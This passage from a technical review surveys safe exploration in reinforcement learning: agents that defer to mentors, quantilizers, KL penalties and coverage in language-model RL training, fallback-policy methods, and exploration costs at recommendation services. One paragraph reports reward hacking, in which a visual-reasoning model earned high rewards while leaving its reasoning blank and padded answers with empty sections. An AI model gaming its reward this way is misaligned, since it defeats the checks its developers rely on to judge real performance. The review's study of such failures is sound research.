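The agent can still improve on its mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. In the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time. But the agent is guaranteed only to match the mentor's performance. If Zonlex's mentor always showed visitors the familiar page, the company would be guaranteed only 50 cents per visitor, even though the best page earns 80.

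All the performance guarantees concern the distant future. Cohen and Hutter know of no bound on how much reward an agent could lose in a finite time in environments this general, and the calculations are far too large for any computer unless the agent considers only very simple models. The performance guarantee also compares the agent with the mentor from the agent's current situation, so an agent that had fallen into a trap could still satisfy it. Any protection against entering the trap comes from the separate theorem about unprecedented events.

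### Recognising unfamiliar situations

An agent could ask for help whenever its situation is unlike any it has asked about before, instead of reasoning about every possible world. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study when this works in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They describe each situation by n numbers and assume that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Copying the mentor's action from a situation at distance d adds at most L·d to the chance of catastrophe, where L is a constant. The agent never sees these chances and can only ask the mentor what to do.

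Their first theorem shows that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor about a shrinking share of situations becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the number of rounds grows, even if the mentor would never cause one.

An example based on their proof shows why. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the range is split into 10,000 equal sections. In every section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk of catastrophe, on average 1 in 40,000. The safe action varies unpredictably between sections, so learning it for one section doesn't help with the others. Over a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in about 900,000 rounds and guesses wrong in about half of them. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe in all million rounds is about 1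 in 77,000.

The agent fails because this mentor's policy has 10,000 unrelated parts. A driver who brakes whenever the car ahead is closer than some fixed distance has a much simpler policy, and each answer from that driver rules out a range of possible distances. Plaut and colleagues' positive results require the mentor's policy to come from a known set that is simple in this sense. (Formally, the set must have finite VC or Littlestone dimension, which are standard measures of how hard a set of rules is to learn. Under the VC condition, the situations must also not be too concentrated in any one region.) Under these conditions, the added risk of catastrophe and the share of rounds in which the agent asks both fall to zero as the number of rounds grows.

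That result covers only the avoidance of catastrophe. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended it to agents that also have to earn reward in a world with traps and an unlimited number of states. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It keeps a weighted list of candidate policies for the mentor and uses the weights to propose an action.
2. It looks for a similar situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took the proposed action. If the nearest one is farther away than a set threshold, it asks again and does what the mentor does.
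3. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
4. In a randomly chosen share of rounds, it asks the mentor anyway and shifts weight to the candidates that predicted the answer correctly.

Suppose one number describes each situation, L is 1 and the agent runs for a million rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the algorithm asks about 31,600 random questions, which keep the number of wrong predictions down to about 32. It acts on a prediction only if the mentor took the same action in a situation within 0.001 of the current one, so a wrong prediction has at most a 0.001 probability of changing what happens next. Over the whole run, the agent has at most about a 3% chance of ending up somewhere the mentor would not have. Ending up there could ruin all million rounds, so the bound on regret is about 31,600.

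This regret compares the agent with the mentor when both start from the same state and follow their own paths. If the agent ends up in Hell and the mentor would have gone to Heaven, the agent's regret is high even if it acts as well as possible in Hell.

In general, Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the number of questions both grow no faster than about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T rounds. The exponent is always below 1, so the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question tends toward zero. But with n = 10 the exponent is 21/22, and the share falls only as 1/T^(1/22). The table gives this share, again omitting constants and logarithms.

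| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Share after a million rounds | Share after a billion rounds | Rounds until the share is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 3% | 1 million |
| 5 | 32% | 18% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 53% | 39% | 10²² |

At one decision per second, 10²² rounds would take about 300 trillion years. The number is so large because the agent needs answers from across the range of possible situations. Having an answer within about 0.1 of every situation takes roughly ten questions if one number describes each situation, 100 if two do, and ten billion if ten do.

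Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent for regret in 2012 for agents that explore on their own in worlds where every mistake is recoverable, so traps may not be what makes learning slow here. Both results are upper bounds, and better algorithms might still learn faster in one case than in the other. But under the known theorems, protecting the agent from irreversible mistakes doesn't worsen the rate at which it learns, provided that a mentor is available and the agent aims only to match the mentor.

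Plaut and colleagues suggest starting the agent with a collection of past situations, so that it wouldn't have to cover the whole range of situations by asking the mentor. They say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it has to measure perfectly how similar two situations are. Reliably detecting unfamiliar situations remains an open problem.

### Slow, costly or mistaken mentors

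Because a cautious agent can learn with a mentor's help, much of the burden of its caution is the mentor's time. Suppose each answer takes a person one minute. Kosoy's 100 delegations would take less than two hours, and the 56,000 delegations implied by the constants in the example above would take about 930 hours. An agent that followed Plaut and colleagues' rate for n = 10 over a million rounds would need more than 8,900 hours of the mentor's time, or over four years of full-time work.

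The theorems count regret and questions separately, so low regret doesn't mean that an agent needs little supervision. One can combine them by counting each question as a loss of some number of rounds' reward. Ignoring constants, a loss of 1,000 rounds' reward per delegation would add only 100,000 to the regret of a million for Kosoy's agent. For the agent with n = 10, a loss of two rounds' reward per question would add up to more than it could earn in a million rounds.

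Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested an agent, Mentee, that defers to its mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In a small simulation, they placed it on a grid of 100 squares, each with a 20% chance of containing a trap that reduced reward by 30 units per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee deferred in about 7% of steps and earned more reward than its mentor. It also earned more than the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. This supports the claim that a weak mentor can be enough, but Mentee's need for help declined slowly, and it is generous to assume a mentor who knows every trap in advance.

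In all these models, the mentor can also answer before anything else happens. That assumption may be reasonable for a surgeon who watches over an operation, but a car on a motorway travels about 60 metres in two seconds, so waiting for an answer could cause a crash. In such cases the agent would need to recognise trouble early enough to stop safely, which these theorems don't cover.

Cohen and Hutter suggest that the mentor could instead be a computer program that people already trust. Its answers would be fast and cheap, but designers would need a program that is already safe in unfamiliar situations, and the agent would be guaranteed only eventually to do as well as that program. Where a good simulator exists, designers might also let the agent encounter traps in it.

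Mistakes by the mentor are the most serious problem for Kosoy's method. Suppose a mentor accidentally takes a disastrous action once in a million times. The agent treats anything the mentor might do as safe, so an agent that wrongly believes this action is best can take it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would take it at most once in 10,000 times. Kosoy's theorem assumes the mentor never makes such mistakes, but no human surgeon or pilot meets that standard.

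Cohen and Hutter, like Plaut and colleagues, assume much less about the mentor, but their agents are only as safe as the mentor. If a mentor has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, it almost certainly causes one within 10,000 rounds, and an agent that does the same has no regret. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor that is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to build the application if no such mentor exists.

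It might demand less of designers if the mentor vetoed dangerous actions instead of choosing actions for the agent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter agree that this would be better if the mentor could recognise every danger, since vetoes interfere less with an agent that is otherwise doing well. But Cohen and Hutter warn that people may fail to recognise a complicated series of actions that leads to disaster, even though they would never carry it out themselves. An experienced engineer might never have put a plant into some strange configuration, yet see nothing wrong when an agent proposes it one harmless-looking step at a time. Copying the engineer is then safer than relying on the engineer's approval, but the agent gives up any useful configuration that the engineer has never tried.

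## Evidence from language-model training

How much mild exploration slows learning depends largely on how often the base policy does something good by chance. Researchers can measure this directly in language models. Developers start from a base model, which has learned to predict text, and train it further with rewards. The base model serves as the base policy, and anyone with a copy can sample thousands of answers and count the correct ones.

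### Coverage and the cost of learning

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, relate this count to the cost of training. In their model, a learner receives a prompt, produces an answer and gets a reward of up to R_max. It tries to come close to π*, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β. Their measure of how well the base model D prepares it is the coverage coefficient:

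C = max over prompts x and answers y of π*(y|x)/D(y|x)

If C is 1,000, π* gives at least one answer 1,000 times as often as the base model does. C is also roughly the number of answers one has to draw from the base model to get a good one.

Training requires someone to generate answers and someone, or some program, to grade them. The same quantity appears in lower bounds on both kinds of work:

min{C, exp(R_max/β)}

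The second term is the largest factor by which the KL formula can raise any answer's probability, so C cannot exceed it.

A learner explores passively if it simply learns from the answers its current policy produces. Foster and colleagues cite a proof that a standard method of this kind can need at least about this many graded answers. A learner explores actively if it seeks out informative answers, for instance by adding a bonus for novelty. One such method needs only about d²·log(1/δ)/ε² graded answers, however poor the coverage, where d is the number of features that determine the reward, ε is how far the learner may fall short of the best penalised score, and δ is the chance of failure.

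Foster and colleagues prove that any learner, even one that explores actively, may have to generate about min{C, exp(R_max/β)} answers unless someone grades at least an eighth of all possible answers. The proof requires a problem with many features, because with only a few, a learner could search through all the ways of weighting them.

Suppose the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a solution gets a reward of 1, and β = 0.05. The best penalised policy solves the problem 99.8% of the time, so C is about 998,000, far below the other term, 485 million. A passive learner can then need about a million graded answers. If five features determine the reward, the active method needs about 7,500 to get within 0.1 of the best penalised score with 95% confidence. Both figures leave out constants. Raising the penalty to β = 0.1 lowers C to about 21,600, but only because the best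 penalised policy then solves the problem just 2% of the time.

Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, uses few grades, and its computation grows roughly in proportion to C. It draws many pairs of answers from the base model but requests grades only for pairs that differ enough from those already graded. Foster and colleagues also prove that methods that build the bonus into training and sample only from the resulting policies can't always run in a practical time with few grades.

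Whether an exploration bonus speeds up learning therefore depends on whether generating answers or grading them takes more work. A program can grade an answer in maths or code almost instantly, so generating answers is usually most of the work, and a model with poor coverage must generate many answers to learn, however it explores. Active exploration saves the most work where each grade requires a person's judgement or a laboratory experiment.

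A quantilizer has good coverage because its cap keeps the coverage coefficient at or below 1/q. With q = 0.01, about one draw in 100 from the base policy falls in the top 1%. This supports the view that a modest goal is easy to learn, although the same cap can leave a large performance gap.

Coverage can also be much better for single steps than for whole answers. In the 20-step lock, each right choice has a probability of one half, even though the whole sequence is rare. Foster and colleagues show that a learner that explores step by step can replace the coverage coefficient for whole answers with one for single steps, under an extra assumption about the form of the best policy.

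### Counting successes before training

Many developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer to a maths or coding problem. In a widely used algorithm called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If every answer in a group is wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from them. GRPO's exploration is passive, so poor coverage should make learning slow.

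In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how slow learning is in an artificial world where they could calculate exactly what the base model would do. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million puzzle games. In these games a key usually opens a chest, but it sometimes jams, and occasionally the lock has changed so that only a hammer works. If the lock changes 5% of the time, the hammer becomes the better choice after the key has failed twice. The researchers varied how often the training games showed a player switching to the hammer at that point, from once in 23 decisions to once in 23,000.

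They then trained the models with GRPO, usually for 200 steps of 512 attempts. Of 210 runs on models that had rarely seen the switch, 138 did not learn to switch for any of the nine kinds of obstacle tested, 53 learned it for all nine, and 19 learned it for some. The best predictor of success was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win. One in ten runs succeeded with 10 such groups, half with 35, and nine in ten with 80.

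When the switch appeared in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer in the training games, all 90 runs failed, and training made the switch even rarer. But at the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs succeeded when given four or eight times as much training, almost exactly as predicted from the count. If the switch were ten times rarer, a run would need about 40 times the original training to have an even chance of success.

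A strong KL penalty had a much smaller effect, raising the number of successful groups a run needed by about half. If the base model switches and wins once in 1,000 attempts and tries each problem 16 times, a run would need about 35,000 attempts to reach even odds without the penalty and 53,000 with it. A lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller, increased the number of successful groups needed two- to threefold.

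This experiment isolates learning speed unusually well because it compares how much experience a model needs to learn the same behaviour with and without the penalty. However, the largest model had only 85 million parameters, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues say the threshold of 35 is specific to their world and training method.

### Removing the KL penalty

Developers of chatbots have long used a KL penalty because they train on a learned model of people's preferences, which is reliable only for answers like those in its training data. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), a study of number puzzles, reported that a strong penalty impeded learning from such a model and that performance fell when the penalty was too weak. In the same study, training on the true reward worked without any penalty.

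Liu, Chen and colleagues made the same distinction for reasoning models in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). A program that checks answers doesn't become less accurate when the model changes, so they dropped the penalty. Dropping it also saved the memory and computation needed to run the base model alongside the one in training. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, a set of difficult school competition problems, after 27 hours of training on eight graphics processors.

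Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University gave another reason in *DAPO* (2025). They considered the restriction unnecessary because they expected a model to move far from its starting point as it learned to reason at length. Their 32-billion-parameter model reached 50% on AIME 2024, compared with 30% for their first attempt with GRPO and 47% for a similar DeepSeek model trained for twice as many steps.

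Neither result shows how much the penalty slowed learning. Liu and colleagues trained without a penalty throughout, and removing the penalty isn't one of the five changes that *DAPO* lists as raising the score from 30% to 50%. The largest gain, 8 points, came from replacing problems on which the model's answers were all right or all wrong.

Models trained without the penalty still face some limits. Standard algorithms clip each update, which discourages raising the probability of any token (a word or part of a word) by more than about 20%. DAPO raised this limit to 28% to make rare choices easier to reinforce, and its score rose by 2 points. A token with a probability of 1% needs about 22 updates to reach 50% at 20% per update, compared with 16 at 28%. But clipping only slows the model down and doesn't limit how far it eventually moves, because the limit on each update is relative to the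 latest policy. The changes therefore compound, as they do when designers keep resetting a quantilizer's base policy.

The argument from accurate grading also addresses only part of the safety problem. A program that checks final answers can't detect harm that it wasn't designed to check for, and models can exploit it too. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a model sometimes earned high rewards while leaving its reasoning blank. When the researchers added a reward for longer answers, some new answers contained extra empty sections.

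### Does the penalty slow training?

Direct comparisons give mixed results. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) found that KL penalties slowed training and lowered average scores. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write code for graphics processors, reported that reward levelled off with a penalty weight of β = 0.001 but not with β = 0. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), the penalty pulled the model back until its divergence from the reference model was close to zero. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's AIME score then stalled.

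A penalty this weak can slow training while providing almost no protection against rare harms. With rewards between 0 and 1, β = 0.001 would in principle let an answer become exp(1,000) times as likely, which is effectively no limit. Learning to solve a problem every time instead of once in 1,000 attempts needs a divergence of only 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000), for a penalty of about 0.007. But a model's style and answer length also change during training. If these changes add 0.05 to the divergence for each token of an 8,000-token answer, the penalty rises to about 0.4, a large part of the reward for a correct answer.

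Other comparisons found little difference, or better results with a penalty. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on maths, and its average accuracy rose from 41.5% to 53.4% with the penalty and 54.0% without. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) applied the penalty only to tokens that the model was fairly sure about. A coding score was 26.6 with no penalty, 29.4 with the penalty set to 0.001 and 26.2 with it set to 0.005. The model learned quickly without a penalty but became repetitive, while at 0.005 it stayed closer to the base model and learned more slowly.

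For harder tasks or weaker reward signals, the penalty can prevent training from failing completely. The visual-spatial model mentioned above collapsed easily without a penalty, and β = 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. In *Where to Look* (2026), a model had to move to a target viewpoint. Training lowered its score from 24.8 to 15.0 with β = 0.05, and to 9.4 with a weaker penalty of β = 0.01. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) studied models that learn from their own confidence instead of from checked answers. A penalty moderately reduced collapse in these models but had little effect on final accuracy.

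A penalty can also protect abilities that training doesn't reward. In *APO* (2025), models trained without a penalty learned visual maths faster and better, but then did worse on general tests. The penalty's strength, β, also matters. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), β = 0.001 left the model's problem-solving intact, while β = 0.1 lowered it by more than five percentage points.

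Only some of these experiments measure learning speed. Training curves such as those in *Kevin* and *APO* show how fast scores rise with and without a penalty. A difference in final scores combines the effects of learning speed, the performance gap, and any collapse during training.

Developers often set the penalty to keep training stable, so removing it isn't always a decision about safety. *Kevin* added a penalty because its model had begun to produce nonsense. The penalty slowed learning, so *Kevin* replaced it with a limit on the size of each training update. That solved the immediate problem but didn't limit the model's total distance from the base model.

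### Moving the base model along

Some developers kept the penalty but changed the reference model. ProRL, a 2025 training method, resets it to a recent copy of the model being trained. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover newer methods, reports that training with a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated divergence eventually dominates the objective. A reset brings the divergence back to zero and lets learning continue.

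*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes the same procedure. When the researchers simply extended their first run, its score on competitive programming problems dropped sharply. At other times, progress stalled while the divergence suddenly rose. Resetting both the reference model and the optimiser, which keeps track of recent updates, restored stability.

As with quantilizers, these resets loosen the overall limit, and they are safe only if someone first checks the new base policy for hidden harm. Here a stalled or falling score prompts the reset, but benchmark scores can't rule out hidden harm.

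### New behaviour or likelier behaviour?

If training only made existing behaviour more common, coverage would limit what a model could learn as well as how fast. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In maths, coding and visual reasoning, trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but their base models solved more with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. In one of the researchers' own runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

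They also checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind rare correct answers. The base model solved 25 of the hardest problems in a grade-school maths set, and it produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. On two competition problems, the base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly found that training changed the distribution of outputs but not how the model internally represented arithmetic errors.

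A KL penalty doesn't seem to cause this narrowing. Many of the trained models came from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which trains with a KL penalty, but the base model also overtook DAPO's model, which was trained without one. However, when Yue and colleagues added a penalty of 0.001 to their own training, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower.

A penalty on distance from the base model does little to preserve rare answers, because this form of KL divergence barely increases when a model drops them. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, it has a 12% chance of solving it within 128. A model that never gives the correct answer, but otherwise copies the base model, has a divergence of only 0.001. With β = 0.001, the penalty is a millionth of a unit of reward. This doesn't explain why pass@128 was lower with the penalty than without it.

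Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that falling pass@k can hide real gains. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 140 steps, about 20 passes through 7,500 problems, with eight attempts per problem and no KL penalty. A model that solves a problem in one of eight attempts is almost certain to solve it within 256, so further training on that problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256 but can still make the model's answers less varied. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

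During this training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Their method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, concentrates training on problems that the model rarely or never solves. The table compares it with ordinary REINFORCE training, which uses a simpler algorithm than GRPO.

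| Benchmark | Base, pass@1 | Gated training, pass@1 | Base, pass@256 | Ordinary training, pass@256 | Gated training, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 75.6% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva | 24.4% | 37.1% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The gated method clearly avoids most of the losses from ordinary training. The evidence that it extends what the model can do is weaker. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the 10-point gain means only three more solved, and pass@256 on the other benchmarks was almost the same as the base model's.

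The method shows that a model can learn from problems it has never solved. When all eight answers are wrong, the method makes each of them less likely, which leaves more probability for untried answers. With ordinary GRPO, the model would learn nothing from that group.

Much of the dispute depends on which problems count as ones the base model can't solve. A base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Chen and colleagues may therefore be seeing rare answers become common, which also happened in the puzzle experiment when training lasted long enough. The loss of rare answers fits this account, since *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes it to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of missing it in eight attempts, and training can favour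 a wrong approach before the right one has succeeded in any attempt.

Small improvements can also combine into what looks like a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains the abilities that emerge in training this way. Success on a long chain of reasoning, as on the long tasks described earlier, depends heavily on the reliability of each step. A model that gets each of 50 steps right 80% of the time completes the chain about once in 70,000 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises that rate to 95%, the model succeeds about once in 13. It can now solve a problem that was out of reach for any ordinary number of attempts, although it has only become more reliable at steps it could already take.

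The puzzle models also generalised in this way. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on a particular obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned to switch tools after failures elsewhere. Estimates based only on how often the base policy takes one exact action can therefore overstate how long learning will take.

Where coverage is poor, a better base policy may help more than a looser limit. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, raised pass@k well above the base model's at every k. If distillation raised a solution's frequency from one in a million attempts to one in 1,000, the minimum average wait for a 0.01-quantilizer to find it would fall from 10,000 episodes to 10, with no change in q. The limit on harm would then depend on the new base policy, so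 the stronger model's behaviour would have to be safe to copy as well as successful.

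## Evidence from control tasks, online services and simulators

A failed attempt at a maths problem does no harm, so experiments on language-model training can measure how fast a model learns but give little information about the harm done while learning. A robot can break something while it learns, and an online service can drive visitors away, so experiments in these settings can measure both speed and harm. Some also test a way to avoid the trade-off between the two, in which the agent makes its mistakes in a simulator, or learns from old records, and then follows a mild policy in the real world.

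### Quantilizers that copied people

Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks. In each, the agent's reward only roughly matched what Carey wanted, and he had recordings of people attempting the task.

| Task | Reward the agent saw | What Carey wanted | What a maximiser did | Recorded attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill | 901 |
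| Hopper | Average forward lean | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Score well without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

To build a quantilizer, he ranked the recorded attempts by the visible reward, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to copy the players' actions in them. He reported results for q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each. He compared these agents with a network that copied all the attempts and with reinforcement learners that maximised the visible reward.

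The quantilizers achieved more of what Carey wanted than the maximisers did in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, only the 0.01-quantilizer in Hopper was clearly better, and the quantilizers in the other two tasks were somewhat worse. These results are weaker than the abstract's claim that quantilization outperformed the baselines. The theory would suggest better results in pinball than in Hopper, since only the pinball task met the conditions for a guarantee. A shortage of data may be part of the reason, as the top 1% of the recordings contains 38 attempts for Hopper but about four for pinball.

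The copying was also too imprecise to preserve the quantilizer's cap exactly. Hopper players could push each joint forward, push it back or leave it alone, and the trained agent applied the average of the pushes it predicted. If players pushed a joint forward half the time and back half the time, the agent would leave it alone, even if no player had ever done so.

The quantilizers learned from recordings of people playing, without playing the game themselves, while the pinball maximiser trained on 50 million frames of its own play. The experiments therefore compare how the finished agents behave, and do not show how much a cap would slow an agent that had to gather its own data.

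### Exploring with a safe policy in reserve

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, let an agent explore but give it a cautious policy to fall back on. Designers set a budget for the harm the agent may do in each episode, and the agent must be able to measure that harm. Before each action, the agent adds the harm it has already done to a pessimistic estimate of the harm still to come if it takes the action and then follows the cautious policy. It takes the action only if the total is below the budget.

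Suppose the budget is 25 and the agent has already done 10 units of harm. If the pessimistic estimate for the next action is 12, the agent takes it. If the estimate is 16, the cautious policy acts instead. The estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty, so unfamiliar actions look more harmful at first and the agent gains more freedom as it learns. Conservative UCB has a similar budget, but for lost reward instead of harm.

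The agent learns a model of the environment from real episodes and does its riskiest exploration inside that model, where it is free to try dangerous actions. An imagined episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would have stepped in, and the agent then receives only a pessimistic estimate of what that policy would have earned. This gives the agent an incentive to find behaviour that doesn't trigger the cautious policy. A bonus for uncertainty also encourages it to explore situations that its model predicts poorly.

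Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent's expected harm stays within the budget in every episode. Its regret over N episodes, against the best policy that respects the same budget, is at most of order

Γ^(7/2)·√N

ignoring other constants. Γ measures how much the agent could learn about the environment, and it can grow with N. The bound on average regret falls to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than about N^(1/7), so the environment has to be fairly predictable from limited data. The cautious policy must also be safe in every version of the environment that the agent initially considers possible.

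In five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car, the cautious policy was trained under one set of physics and the agent then learned under another. The agent's average harm stayed within the budget throughout learning in every task. It also earned at least about as much reward as any other safe learner that kept to the budget.

As in the earlier example of the robot learning to walk, though, an acceptable average can still include a bad episode. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of constraint and notes that the constraint limits expected harm but not the harm in each run.

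The comparison has no fully unrestricted learner, so it can't show how much the budget slowed learning. But another test by Wendl and colleagues suggests that the choice of fallback matters a lot. In that test, a robot had to look for a target half the size of the one it had trained on. The robot stayed safe with a simple braking rule as its fallback, but it learned more slowly than with the trained policy. Even with the trained policy as a fallback, an agent that otherwise started from scratch did not learn the task within 200 episodes. A good base policy therefore helped mainly by starting the agent close to success.

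### Speed and harm in other control tasks

*CRAX* (2026), a collection of simulated tasks for comparing safe learners, records both learning speed and harm. It measures speed as the area under the training reward curve, as a share of the area an agent would get by performing at the best final level from the start. If reward rises steadily for the first fifth of training and then stays at its maximum, the score is 0.9. If the rise takes four-fifths of training, the score is 0.6, even though both agents reach the same final reward. The methods ranked differently on this measure than on final reward, so final reward is a poor guide to how much a method slows learning.

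How much a limit restricts an agent also depends on the task. In two of the *CRAX* tasks, even an unrestricted learner finished within the limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applied one limit of 20 units of harm to every task in a benchmark. All four methods earned almost no reward in two tasks that involved pushing an object or pressing a button, but three of the four earned more than 23 in a navigation task. The final scores don't show whether the agents in the failed tasks learned too slowly or whether no policy within the limit could do well.

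Other comparisons vary widely. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that two cautious learners did much less harm than an unrestricted one across eight tasks, while earning competitive rewards. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) had agents work out unstated limits by watching experts. In one task, this cut average harm from 299 units to 70. In another, harm fell to 57, but the agent earned a slightly negative reward, so it was not useful.

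### What exploration costs online services

When a recommendation service explores, it loses some engagement immediately, and any gain from what it learns comes much later. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, studied this on a Google short-video service with billions of users. Ordinary experiments there compare users who get an exploring system with users who don't, and often find no change in engagement or a loss. This is partly because both groups share the same videos. Once the first group has discovered a good video, the system can recommend it to everyone, so the comparison misses the benefit.

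Su and colleagues therefore divided the videos as well as the users, so that 5% of users, for example, would explore 5% of the catalogue. The system reserved some places for new or little-seen videos in one group, while in the other it filled every place with the videos it predicted would do best. They then counted the videos that succeeded after their reserved exposure had ended. Over three months, exploration led to 48% more videos with over 10,000 positive responses and 54% more with over ten million.

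To find out whether users benefit from a larger stock of successful videos, Su and colleagues hid random parts of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. This is only indirect evidence that exploration helps, because hiding existing videos isn't the exact reverse of discovering new ones. They caution that the benefit may level off as the catalogue grows. In a separate six-week test, they added randomness to the system's predictions where it was uncertain, and the number of satisfied users rose, so the gains from exploration outweighed the losses within the experiment.

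Dividing a catalogue can itself distort the results. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) ran the same recommendation policy in every group and changed only how many creators supplied new or little-seen posts. With fewer creators, users finished 19% fewer of these posts. Exploration may therefore have different effects in a small part of a catalogue than in the whole.

*PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied new content at Pinterest without splitting the catalogue. It compared users who saw only content from before the experiment with users who also saw new content, and kept the comparison fair by removing an equal amount of content at random from the second group's supply. It reports that better long-term retention outweighed the short-term loss, but does not quantify that loss. In 2025, new content raised the number of shopping sessions by 18.5%. That figure measures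 the effect of having any new content at all, some of which would probably have reached users without deliberate exploration.

*Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports a live test that allows a rough estimate of the immediate loss from exploration. The ordinary system used 64.1% of its showings on options that turned out not to be the best. A version that kept more of what it had already learned when a new option arrived reduced this to 50.6%, and its main engagement measure was 0.19% higher. If the whole gain came from the extra showings of the best option, the other options were only about 1.4% worse on average, and exploration reduced the ordinary system's engagement by about 0.9% compared with always showing the best option.

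Companies can also limit the cost by exploring rarely. When Pinterest chooses between versions of an advertisement, according to *PinDCO* (2026), it shows the version with the highest predicted score except in a small share of cases, when it picks one of the others at random. Suppose that share is 5%, there are ten other versions, and each earns 10% less than the favourite. Exploration then costs only 0.5% of revenue, but the company needs 200,000 showings to collect 1,000 of any one alternative. (These numbers are illustrative.)

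Restricting which options a system may explore can help it find more. *From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to show users of Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform, videos from categories they hadn't seen in the previous 15 days. It compared random choices with videos that the ranking model had scored highly within the previous day or month but that had never been shown to that user.

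| Source of the added videos | Change in newly encountered categories | Change in total video views |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | +0.12% | −0.17% |
| High scores from the past day | +0.55% | +0.02% |
| High scores from the past 30 days | +3.47% | +0.36% |

Only the 3.47% gain was statistically significant. The random videos brought no measurable benefit, while the restricted choice introduced users to more categories without measurably reducing views. A quantilizer that explores only among its highest-ranked actions might benefit in the same way. But the experiment measured what users encountered, not how quickly the ranking model learned from their responses. Restricting the choice this way would also exclude good videos that the model wrongly scores low.

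### Moving exploration to simulators and old records

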